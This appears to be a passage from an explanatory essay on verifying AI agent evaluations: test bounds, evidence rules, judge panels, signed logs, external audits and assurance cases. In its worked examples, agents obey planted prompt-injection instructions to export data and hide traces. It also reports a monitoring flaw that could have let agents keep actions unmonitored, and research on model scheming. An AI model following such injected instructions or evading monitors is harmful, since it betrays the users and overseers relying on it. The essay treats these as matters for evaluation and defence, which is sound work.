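Huang uses 114 rather than 456 because the recordings contain four attempts at each of 114 tasks. If a task gives the agent no reason to make two calls at once, four clean attempts at it show little more than one. Treating all 456 runs as independent would lower the bound to 0.65 percent, about a quarter of its value with 114, without any new evidence (Huang prints 0.66, the result of the shortcut).

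The bound for the refund service has the same weakness. R-0417 gives a bound of 0.15 percent, which assumes that the requests are independent. If the shop's testers had produced them by varying 50 template messages, and the service's behaviour depended mainly on the template, the effective sample size would be closer to 50 than to 2,000. A sample of 50 would give a bound of 5.8 percent. The shop also cannot establish very low bounds this way at a reasonable cost. A bound of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 independent tests with no violations.

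The test cases also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the system. The benchmark's designers wrote the telecom tasks rather than drawing them at random from a real company's calls, so even the 2.6 percent applies only to tasks of that kind. This is partly why Huang leaves the risk of failed outcomes unestablished.

Test results are also harder to interpret when an agent can try something repeatedly. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 test of whether Google's Gemini 1.0 models could complete a potentially dangerous task in four steps. The testers had started each model ten times at the beginning of each step, and each model had failed all 40 attempts. At 97.5 percent confidence, this record is compatible with a success rate as high as about 8.8 percent at every step.

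Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make in use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures in the test record support a limit of 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each step it has completed, the limit is only ten. The test record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

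Both figures also assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of success at a step is never higher in use than it was from the testers' prepared starting point. The test did not check this assumption. It would be false for an agent that learns from its failures, or for one whose attempts all depend on a common hidden cause, such as whether a particular password works.

### Adding bounds, and the missing term

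Upper bounds on the rates of different violations can be added together. Suppose the shop tests 2,000 requests from its ordinary traffic to look for payments to closed accounts, and another 1,000 to look for refunds larger than the purchase price. It finds no violations, so the upper bounds are 0.15 and 0.3 percent, each at 95 percent confidence. The probability that a request breaks at least one of the two rules is then at most 0.45 percent. The chances that each bound is wrong also add up, so the combined bound has only 90 percent confidence. If the shop wants 95 percent overall, it can calculate each bound at 97.5 percent, which raises the total to 0.55 percent.

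Adding the two bounds works even if the violations tend to occur together, because the sum can overstate the total but not understate it. However, the combined bound gets looser as the number of rules grows. The shop could get a tighter bound by checking all 2,000 requests against both rules and counting those that break either one. If it found none, the bound for both rules together would be 0.15 percent.

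Such a sum can include only upper bounds for the same deployment and the same distribution of requests. An exact claim contributes zero as long as its assumptions hold. A pass on a named test set can't be used unless someone argues that the test set represents real use. The zero for the gate can't be included in a sum for the service without a gate.

The same arithmetic explains why a low rate of failed outcomes does not limit rule violations. Some violations occur in runs that the benchmark fails, and their probability cannot exceed the failure rate, u. The others occur in runs that the benchmark passes. If b is an upper bound on the probability of a run that passes and breaks a rule, then

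probability of a violation ≤ u + b

Someone who measures only outcomes can estimate u but learns nothing about b. An agent could complete every task and break a rule each time, in which case u would be zero and b would be 100 percent. In the telecom recordings, 160 of 456 runs, or 35 percent, passed and broke a rule, subject to the reservations above about those 160. Running the benchmark more often or predicting its scores better would not reduce the uncertainty about b, because estimating b requires checking runs against the rules.

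### When evidence counts as proof

The ledger starts from the verdicts of checkers, but a verdict can rest on poor evidence. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) sets out rules for deciding when a piece of evidence shows that an agent did something. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which created and maintains both the specification and the test software behind its three main worked examples. The specification is open, and its software runs without the company's products. The specification also defines a portable record for evaluation results, but readers can judge its rules on evidence separately.

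Under the witness rule, evidence can show an agent's behaviour only if it comes from a source that records behaviour, such as the agent's own answers and tool calls, logged changes to the system's state, or a human reviewer's findings. The result of a tool call counts only alongside the call itself. Messages from users, retrieved documents and policy texts can provide context, but they are not evidence of what the agent did. If a customer writes "you already refunded my closed account", the message shows that she believes it, while the payments agent's call to the bank would show that the refund happened.

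A claim counts as "proven" under the specification if it meets three conditions:

- Ordinary code or an identified person decided it. An AI model's decision does not qualify.
- It cites at least one piece of evidence that satisfies the witness rule and points to the exact words, tool call or calculation. A reference to a whole turn of conversation is too vague.
- The check observed exactly the behaviour in the claim. If it observed only a narrower stand-in, the stand-in must have recurred every time the testers repeated the scenario.

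Two of Bousetouane's examples differ only in whether the behaviour recurred. An agent that assesses credit applications received a message with a fake system notice telling it to export data to an outside email address and then delete the address from its notes. The agent made the tool call and reported that it had complied. The software treats such a call as a proxy for the broader behaviour of obeying untrusted instructions. The agent made the call in all five repeats, so the claim is proven. An exam-grading agent also followed a planted instruction at first but did not do so in any of its five repeats, so that claim remains unproven.

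Five repeats are very few for this purpose, since by the formula for zero violations, five clean repeats are compatible with a recurrence rate of up to 45 percent. EIO-Agents partly compensates by keeping the original incident in the record, so a reviewer still sees that it happened. The shop could avoid the problem for its own strict rule, because a payment to an account with the status "closed" is the forbidden behaviour rather than a stand-in for it, so one logged case would be enough to show a violation.

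The release rule turns these findings into a recommendation. Only a proven failure, or a use that the deployer has declared prohibited, can block a release automatically. Any other serious finding leads to review by a person, who decides. If there are no serious findings, the recommendation is to pass. The credit agent and the exam grader both scored 49 overall, but the software blocked the credit agent and sent the exam grader to review.

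### Why a panel of AI judges cannot block a release

Many evaluations use AI models, often several at once, to judge what an agent did. A model's decision can never count as proven, so even a unanimous panel can trigger only a review, never an automatic block. Bousetouane argues that agreement can raise confidence in an interpretation of the evidence but does not change the evidence. For example, if ten judges agree that a payment took place but the log doesn't contain one, there is still no record of a payment in the log.

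In the three main examples, the panel produced 47 findings and none was proven, but that follows from the definition and doesn't show how often the judges were right. A better reason for caution is that the software rejected another 77 of the panel's decisions because they cited no admissible evidence. For 70 of these, the only support was a quotation that the software could not find in any source. All three examples come from the company's own test software, and other panels may quote more reliably.

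Independent research supports the caution about agreement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which here is about 3.5. More accurate judges did not solve the problem. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

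A serious objection to the release rule is that some harms can be found only by judgement. If a medical agent invents a clinical fact in fluent prose, a simple program won't detect it. In one of Bousetouane's own examples, the panel produced 30 findings about a healthcare agent. All of the agent's behavioural failures were of this sort, so the software only recommended review, but it blocked the credit agent, which had one reproducible tool call. A patient might reasonably think these priorities were the wrong way round.

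Bousetouane acknowledges this trade-off but replies that the panel's findings stay in the record with their severity, and that an agent under review may not be released until a person has decided. A company that wants such failures to stop a release can declare the use prohibited in advance. It can also have a person examine the findings, and that person's decision can count as proven if it cites the agent's exact words.

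The reply is adequate if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to examine 30 findings. If a hurried reviewer confirmed whatever the panel found, the panel's opinion would be treated as proof, and the record would show only that a human had decided. The rule also classifies evidence by who made the decision, not by how often such decisions are right. Bousetouane acknowledges that a check in code can be wrong, and Huang's rule checker shows how, because every verdict depends on one reading of the policy. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, however, the majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93 percent of 400 pairs, even though the models shared errors.

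Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring judges against a small set of trusted examples before relying on their verdicts. For a requirement such as "treat customers fairly", the shop could have its staff label 200 transcripts and record how often the panel disagreed with those labels, including the cases where every judge made the same mistake. The panel's verdicts would still not count as proven under EIO-Agents, but the reviewer would have an error rate to go with them.

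## How a reader can check that a record is authentic and true

Suppose the shop sends record R-0417 to its insurer. The underwriter needs to find out whether anyone has altered the record since the shop issued it, whether the shop did issue it, whether its conclusions follow from the test data, and whether the data fairly represent the refund service. Software can determine whether the record was altered and can do much of the checking for the next two questions. It cannot show that the data are fair, because a record of a test that never took place can still pass the other three checks.

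### Digests, signatures and attestations

A reader can use a digest to check whether a file has changed. The shop computes the digest by running the record through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. The underwriter runs the function on her own copy and compares the result with the shop's digest. If somebody has changed "12 cases timed out" to "2 cases timed out", the two digests will differ.

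The reader has to get the original digest from a source that a forger cannot alter. If it arrives in the same email as the record, anyone who edits the record can calculate a new digest and replace the original. An extra space or a different order of fields also changes the digest, even when the meaning stays the same. Producers therefore put a record into one fixed layout, called its canonical form, before they hash it.

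A digital signature shows who issued the record. The shop creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Its software calculates the signature from the record and the private key, and the underwriter's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the record. Any change to the record breaks the match, so the signature also reveals alterations. But a forger could send the underwriter his own public key and claim it is the shop's. To prevent this, an organisation she already trusts can issue a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to the shop.

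If a thief copies the shop's private key on 20 November, a signature from 4 November is still valid, but the thief can sign new records and backdate them. The underwriter then needs evidence from another source that R-0417 existed before the theft.

An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party, and its value depends on what that party could know. The shop's quality team can attest that it tested release 3.2 on 3 November. Only the model's supplier can attest which model it was serving under the alias "standard" that morning, and R-0417 can't identify the payments agent's model without that information. Each signature shows who made the statement but doesn't show whether it is true.

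### Append-only logs

A shop that signs its records can still sign two versions of R-0417 and send the better one to the insurer, or quietly replace a record that has become awkward. A transparency log makes both harder, because anyone can check that its operator has only ever added entries. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such logs for the actions of AI agents, using a design borrowed from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes wrongly issued website certificates.

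The log's software first hashes each entry. It then hashes the results in pairs, and the results of that in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root:

leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The leading 0 or 1 keeps anyone from passing off a hash in the middle of the tree as an entry. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator periodically signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed summary is called a tree head.

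To show that R-0417 is the third of eight entries, the operator supplies three hashes: one for the fourth entry, one covering the first and second, and one covering the fifth to eighth. The underwriter combines them with the hash of her own copy and should get the signed root. For a log with a million entries, the proof would need only about 20 hashes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. If a tree head from 5 November covers R-0417 and the log's operator is honest about the time, the record existed before the key was stolen.

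The same structure lets a company reveal part of its data. The shop could put all 2,000 transcripts in a tree and give the underwriter the signed root. She would choose 50 at random, and the shop would have to produce those 50 and prove that they were in the tree when it signed the root. If 100 of the 2,000 transcripts contradicted the record, her sample would miss all of them only about 7 percent of the time. The shop could still have invented the transcripts before it built the tree.

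Malkapuram and colleagues overstate what a log can detect. In one of their examples, agents would gather evidence for FedRAMP, the US government's security authorisation for cloud services, and people would approve it. They write that with a log of every step, agents could not fabricate or modify evidence without detection. The log would expose a later modification, but an agent that made up the result of a security scan and then logged it would create a valid entry.

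A log can also be intact but incomplete, and no proof about its entries can reveal actions that never reached it. In mid-2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

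A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show them to different readers. Readers can catch this only if they compare the tree heads they received or rely on an independent witness to compare them.

### Rebuilding a record from its data

The Portable Evaluation Record, the record format in Bousetouane's EIO-Agents specification, is mainly designed to show whether conclusions follow from the data. The evaluator collects the raw material of a test, such as the agent's answers, its tool calls and the judges' votes, in a file called a bundle. An open-source program then converts the bundle into a record with 14 fixed blocks. The program calculates the scores, the findings and the release recommendation from the individual claims. It takes the explanations from 36 fixed templates, so no model writes them. Anyone who runs the same version of the program on the same bundle should therefore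 get an identical record, with an identical digest.

Bousetouane tests this on the record of the credit agent, which contains 243 claims and a recommendation to block the agent's release. He changed the recommendation from BLOCK to PASS by hand. The edited file still looked like an ordinary report, but it failed three checks:

- The format does not allow a PASS in a record that still lists conditions for blocking.
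- When the software applied the release rule to those conditions again, it got BLOCK.
- When it rebuilt the record from the bundle, the result did not match the edited file.

The underwriter could run the format check and the release rule using only the record, and this would catch a clumsy edit. A more careful forger would edit the bundle and generate a new, fully consistent record from it. To detect that, she would need the original bundle or a digest she trusted. The shop might be reluctant to hand over a bundle full of customers' messages, so in practice only people it allows to see the data can rebuild the record.

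A matching digest shows only that the record follows from the bundle. Bousetouane states that it does not show that the bundle came from a real run, and one of his examples illustrates this. In it, a fictional evaluator called "acme-evals" assesses a short customer-support conversation. The bundle was written by hand, yet it produces a record that recommends release, and rebuilding that record gives a matching digest. The example is labelled "fictional" and is there to show that different evaluators can use the format, but a dishonest company could do the same thing and leave out the label.

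The format helps readers notice what an honest evaluator left out. Each record has to list the situations that a test in its field should cover but this one did not, with a reason such as "never selected" or "not implemented". The credit agent's record lists 20 such situations. Signatures are planned but not yet supported, so a reader has to establish in some other way who produced a record.

### Evidence that crosses organisations

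If all the evidence about a system comes from the company that runs it, checking the record more carefully will not make that evidence more independent. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, use the term "evidence laundering" for the resulting danger, in which a compromised system signs a false account and the valid signature makes it look trustworthy. Li and Xia, who work at an AI subsidiary of China Mobile, published a reference model in September 2026 for cases where one organisation has to rely on evidence that another controls.

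In the paper's opening example, a company's agent renews a cloud service. The provider sees a valid request but cannot see what the employee asked for or what limits the company placed on the agent. The company can send its log, but the log is part of the account the provider is trying to check.

Their solution is a shared file called a trust-evidence envelope. It begins with a manifest that identifies the action, the organisations involved, who will rely on the evidence and for what purpose. Nobody may edit the manifest, so a correction requires a new version linked to the old one. Each organisation then adds its own attestations and cannot overwrite anyone else's. For a live refund, the shop could attest that it authorised the payment, and the bank could attest that the money left at 10:02. The bank's attestation is stronger evidence for the underwriter than a second one from the shop,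 because the shop does not control it. R-0417 has no such second source because the bank in that test was simulated.

The envelope has to show a declared gap wherever evidence is missing or withheld. Supplying the digest of a withheld file does not close the gap, because nobody can judge a file's contents from its digest. An organisation that discloses only part of its evidence has to list the fields it omitted and describe its redactions.

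Disputes also stay in the record. Suppose the shop's log shows that the service refused a refund, but the bank's record shows that the money went out. The bank can add a challenge that identifies the disputed attestation and gives the bank's grounds, its counter-evidence, the remedy it wants and a deadline for a response. Any later decision becomes another entry. The original attestation and the challenge both remain, so a reader can see afterwards what each side claimed.

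Li and Xia designed the envelope carefully but did not build it. They worked through three imagined scenarios and proposed a way to test future implementations. The envelope would be excessive for most records. They recommend it only if the evidence is spread across organisations, someone has to rely on it without taking the producer's word, and it has to remain usable after a failure or dispute. An internal check meets none of these conditions. The design also offers no protection if every accepted source colludes.

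### An assessor inside the company

Claims about how a company trains and monitors its own AI often have no equivalent of the bank. Li and Xia's alternative is a qualified assessor who states what they examined and the limits of the examination. The clearest recent examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model's behaviour or aims depart from what its developers intended. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

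*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment of the report's internal version, done for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This is less reassuring than Anthropic's own argument, because the reason weakens as models become more capable.

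They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods often miss a higher risk, a reassuring result is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, with invented figures, that the methods would give a reassuring result 95 percent of the time if the risk were low and 80 percent of the time if it were high. A reassuring result would then multiply the odds of low risk by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who began with odds of 3 to 1 would end with odds of about 3.6 to 1, regardless of the report's length.

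The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who used a digest to confirm that they had an exact copy of the public report would still have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight. The review used only Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could find weaknesses in the argument more easily than they could discover missing facts. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that an earlier report, about the risks of AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

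### Access and publication rights

The value of an assessor's opinion depends partly on what the assessor could see and was free to publish. These terms changed quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four groups.

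| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review for Anthropic | Internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto | Anthropic could redact any part |
| Anthropic and METR, announced October | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
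| OpenAI's pilot, July to August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood; code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only | OpenAI could redact, and the groups could not independently disclose that it had |
| OpenAI's assessments, announced November | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope | Groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

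Anthropic's arrangement gives one group unusually broad access, which makes it easier to follow a problem from one system to another. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI has split the work among four groups, so readers depend less on any one group's judgement, but an agreed scope may exclude the problem. When systems change often, a delayed finding may appear after the company has replaced the model it concerns.

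In both cases the company chooses its assessors, which experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR does accept access to the companies' models and free use of them, and it could not do this work without the access.

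### Confidentiality and its cost

Companies have real reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

This approach can keep important evidence from readers, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

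Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR.

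The argument works well for instructions that a competitor could follow. It is weaker for evidence that monitoring failed, unless publishing that evidence would help someone evade the monitoring. Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping its methods secret, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

Readers lose the most from redaction when the evidence is ambiguous. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who could see it might weigh it differently. The same problem affects METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement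 of how plausible that is.

Cryptography can help with some claims. Malkapuram and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which can show a reader that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The shop might use one to prove that none of its logged transcripts contains a payment. Such a proof works for statements that software can compute, but not for conclusions like METR's, which required interpreting interviews and conflicting measurements.

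Assessors can at least tell readers how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment of Anthropic states the opposite and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. These statements show readers that they should treat the two reports differently, without revealing anything confidential.

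R-0417 could include a similar entry. If the shop withholds its transcripts because they contain customers' details, the record should state this, name any outsider who has read them, and give that person's view on whether the result depends on anything the underwriter cannot see.

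## Assurance cases: connecting evidence to a claim about the system

Suppose the shop answers its insurer by sending everything it has: record R-0417 with its transcripts, a proof about the payments code, an audit of the agents' permissions and six months of monitoring logs. Even if every file is genuine, the underwriter does not know which claim each one supports, whether the files together cover that claim, or what she has to take on trust. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, quote an engineer whose project had extensive safety documents that people found hard to navigate until an assurance case connected each piece of evidence to an argument.

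An assurance case starts with a claim about the system and divides it into narrower claims until a record can support each one directly. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the step she doubts.

The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Defence, aviation, railways, offshore energy and carmaking followed. The method suits regulators who set goals rather than prescribe designs, and who leave each company to show how it has met those goals. Since 2024, AI researchers have drafted safety cases for the most capable models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included the idea in their safety policies.

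### Notations for writing a case

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents a case as a diagram. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, describe its six core elements:

- A goal is a claim.
- A strategy explains how narrower goals support a broader one.
- A solution, despite its name, is a reference to evidence.
- A context gives a definition or background that readers need.
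- An assumption is a statement that the authors accept without evidence.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice in the argument.

In Goal Structuring Notation, one kind of arrow shows what supports a goal or strategy, and another links it to its context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a goal that nobody has argued for yet. The current definition is version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), whose volunteers maintain it.

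Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has three main elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement, evidence is an artefact that establishes a fact, and an argument is the rule that leads from evidence or narrower claims to the claim they support. The UK Ministry of Defence also recommends claim trees, which its guidance, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, treats as a simplified form of GSN.

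Diagrams are awkward for software to process, and tools that stored GSN as structured data each used their own version. The Object Management Group, a software standards consortium, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a common format for exchanging cases between tools. A metamodel is a set of rules for what a file may contain and how its parts may connect. In SACM, an evidence entry can point to the test report, and authors can define terms once and reuse them. Each claim also has a status, which may be asserted, assumed, in need of support, true by agreement, defeated by counter-evidence, or taken from another case.

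Software can therefore list every unsupported claim in a case of several hundred pages or detect that a test report is missing, but it cannot determine whether the report is a good reason to believe the claim. Wei and colleagues helped create both GSN and SACM, so their preference for SACM is unsurprising. They acknowledge that although SACM can join the cases for a train's on-board and trackside equipment into a single file, two sound cases for the parts do not guarantee that the whole is safe.

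### A case for the refund service

The invented case below is for release 3.3 of the refund service. This release adds the gate that checks each account's status before a payment. The labels follow *Syntax in YAML*, the documentation for a tool that reads GSN from plain text.

- G1 (goal): Release 3.3 never refunds a closed account.
  - C1 (context): Bill of materials 91 lists the parts of release 3.3. An account is closed from the moment the customer or the shop ends it.
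  - S1 (strategy): Argue that every refund passes through the gate and that the gate refuses closed accounts.
    - A1 (assumption): The status that the gate reads is the account's true status when the money leaves.
    - G2 (goal): Every refund passes through the gate.
      - Sn1 (evidence): Record R-0502, an audit showing that the bank accepts payment orders only from the gate.
    - G3 (goal): The gate refuses any payment to an account that the database lists as "closed".
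      - Sn2 (evidence): Record R-0503, a computer-checked proof about the gate's code.

R-0417 is omitted because it describes release 3.2, which had no gate. The notation does not allow evidence to support a strategy directly, so the case needs G2 and G3 to state explicitly what each record shows.

The weakest inference is the step from G2 and G3 to G1. G1 is about accounts that really are closed, but G3 covers only those that the database lists as closed. Only A1 connects the two, and the case contains no evidence for it. Better evidence for G2 or G3 would not fill that gap. If customers can close an account by phone and staff enter those closures the next morning, the gate would allow refunds to closed accounts all night, even though it works exactly as proved.

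The shop has three reasonable responses. It can turn A1 into a goal and collect evidence on how quickly closures reach the database. It can change the service, so that staff enter phone closures during the call and the database locks an account while a payment is in progress. Or it can narrow G1 to accounts that the database lists as closed when the gate checks them. The third option takes almost no effort and makes the argument much stronger, but it gives the insurer a narrower claim.

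Writing the case put assumption A1 where someone who knew about the delay in the phone closures could object to it. The case did not reveal the delay, so someone had to know about it already. A safety analyst quoted in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) described this effect: "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?"

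### Reusable templates for AI systems

Engineers have traditionally written each safety case from scratch. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (January 2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that this is too slow for AI, where systems change quickly and many teams have never written one. They reviewed 112 studies and used them to build templates, each combining a type of claim with a suitable argument and kinds of evidence.

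Claims in assurance cases can be grouped into three types. Some assert that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system. Constrained claims hold only within stated limits, such as text-only requests from authorised staff. Capability-limited claims depend on something the system cannot or will not do.

For the last type, Lee and colleagues separate limits that the design enforces from limits intrinsic to the model. The refund service's gate is an enforced limit. If the payments agent refused closed accounts only because of its training, that limit would be intrinsic. The customer might see the same refusal in both cases, but the shop would need different evidence. The shop can inspect the gate's code, but it would have to test whether people could persuade the agent to stop refusing.

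There are five main types of argument. The refund examples are invented.

| Type of argument | Why the claim should hold | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | The safeguards together meet the requirement | Every refund passes through a gate that refuses closed accounts |
| Comparative | The system is no worse than a baseline | The agents refund closed accounts no more often than human staff did |
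| Causal | The developers have found and dealt with the causes of failure | Earlier errors came from day-old data, and the gate reads live data |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is within a limit | At most one request in 1,000 leads to a wrong refund |
| Normative | The developers followed a recognised standard | The shop complies with a standard for payment software |

Evidence can come from tests, comparisons, simulations and risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proof, analysis of a model's internal workings, or records of real use. These categories overlap by design, and one case may use several.

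The review found faults in existing cases. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe. Many did not say how independent, recent or repeatable their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues therefore require every completed template to include a comparator or threshold, standards for evidence, and the events that trigger a new check.

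These requirements are more valuable than the classification. Naming an argument "comparative" does not improve it. One of the paper's examples is that system X is safe because it is similar to system Y, which is safe. A release of the refund service that lets the planning agent send money would be similar to the current one in almost every respect, but the safety of the current release would not show that the new one is safe. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders. An illustration can show that people can apply the templates, but not that cases written with them contain fewer mistakes.

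### How much AI developers should borrow from older industries

Feakins and colleagues, writing in March 2026, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" and left out much of the practice. They set out the reasoning that they believe led those researchers to adopt the method, then add a condition to it:

- Fact: People have used safety cases in safety-critical industries.
- Premise: Those industries offer techniques that can carry over to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.
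- Conclusion: Developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.
- Condition: If researchers carry over none of the relevant techniques, the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

That is true, but the reasoning holds only if those safety cases worked, and some did not. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. They draw the idea from a 2009 British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan.

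The premise is partly true even by the account of Feakins and colleagues, who expect mathematical proof and many of the older industries' numerical methods to work poorly on large neural networks. Other practices should carry over. Engineers in those industries list the hazards, remove the ones they can and reduce the rest, and then a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. A training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Under the older practice, someone would have to accept responsibility for the scheming that remained and record why.

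According to Feakins and colleagues, AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and in effect rest on the argument that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step. They also cite a safety case that provides evidence, but no argument, for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

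The condition, taken literally, applies only if researchers have borrowed nothing. But they have borrowed the notations, the division of claims and some of the methods for analysing risk, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. The argument therefore weakens the support that older industries give to AI safety cases but does not remove it.

The best reply on behalf of the AI researchers is that they cannot yet rely on design decisions as an engine maker can. An engineer can predict what a thicker fan blade will do when a bird hits it, but a developer who changes a model's training data usually has to test the model to find out what changed. Lee and colleagues similarly describe AI cases as moving from justification by design to justification by behaviour. The reply also does not depend on whether writing down arguments helped the nuclear industry, because doing so can expose a missing step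 either way.

But a case built only on tests is no stronger than the tests' ability to detect the problem. METR's reviewers doubted that the methods in Anthropic's Risk Report had this ability. Evidence from development can support the claim in a different way. For example, a model's failure to explain how to make a weapon is more reassuring when the developer also removed such material from the training data. Feakins and colleagues sketch such a case for two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that only appear to share their developers' aims. For each, they seek evidence from development, release and later use. Their practical advice is sound even though their formal argument proves less than they suggest.

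### What practitioners report

Companies rarely publish full assurance cases, because the cases contain trade secrets and describe remaining risks. Researchers have therefore mostly studied assurance cases by questioning the people who write and review them.

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years in systems assurance. All 19 used review by colleagues or outsiders to gain confidence in a case, and nine used checklists. Twelve used defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt part of the argument. Seventeen said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, though three had also seen it do harm. Fourteen used the results to communicate with others, but only six used them to support a decision to deploy a system.

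Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of methods that express confidence in a case as a number. One had a positive opinion, and only two had used such methods on a real system. An analyst using these methods puts figures on each part of the argument and then calculates a figure for the top claim. Some of the objections are practical. At two figures per element, a case with 500 elements would need 1,000 judgements, and nobody could say whether a final 0.82 was good enough.

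There is also empirical evidence against these methods. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples in several papers, but had little success or found that the methods gave implausible results.

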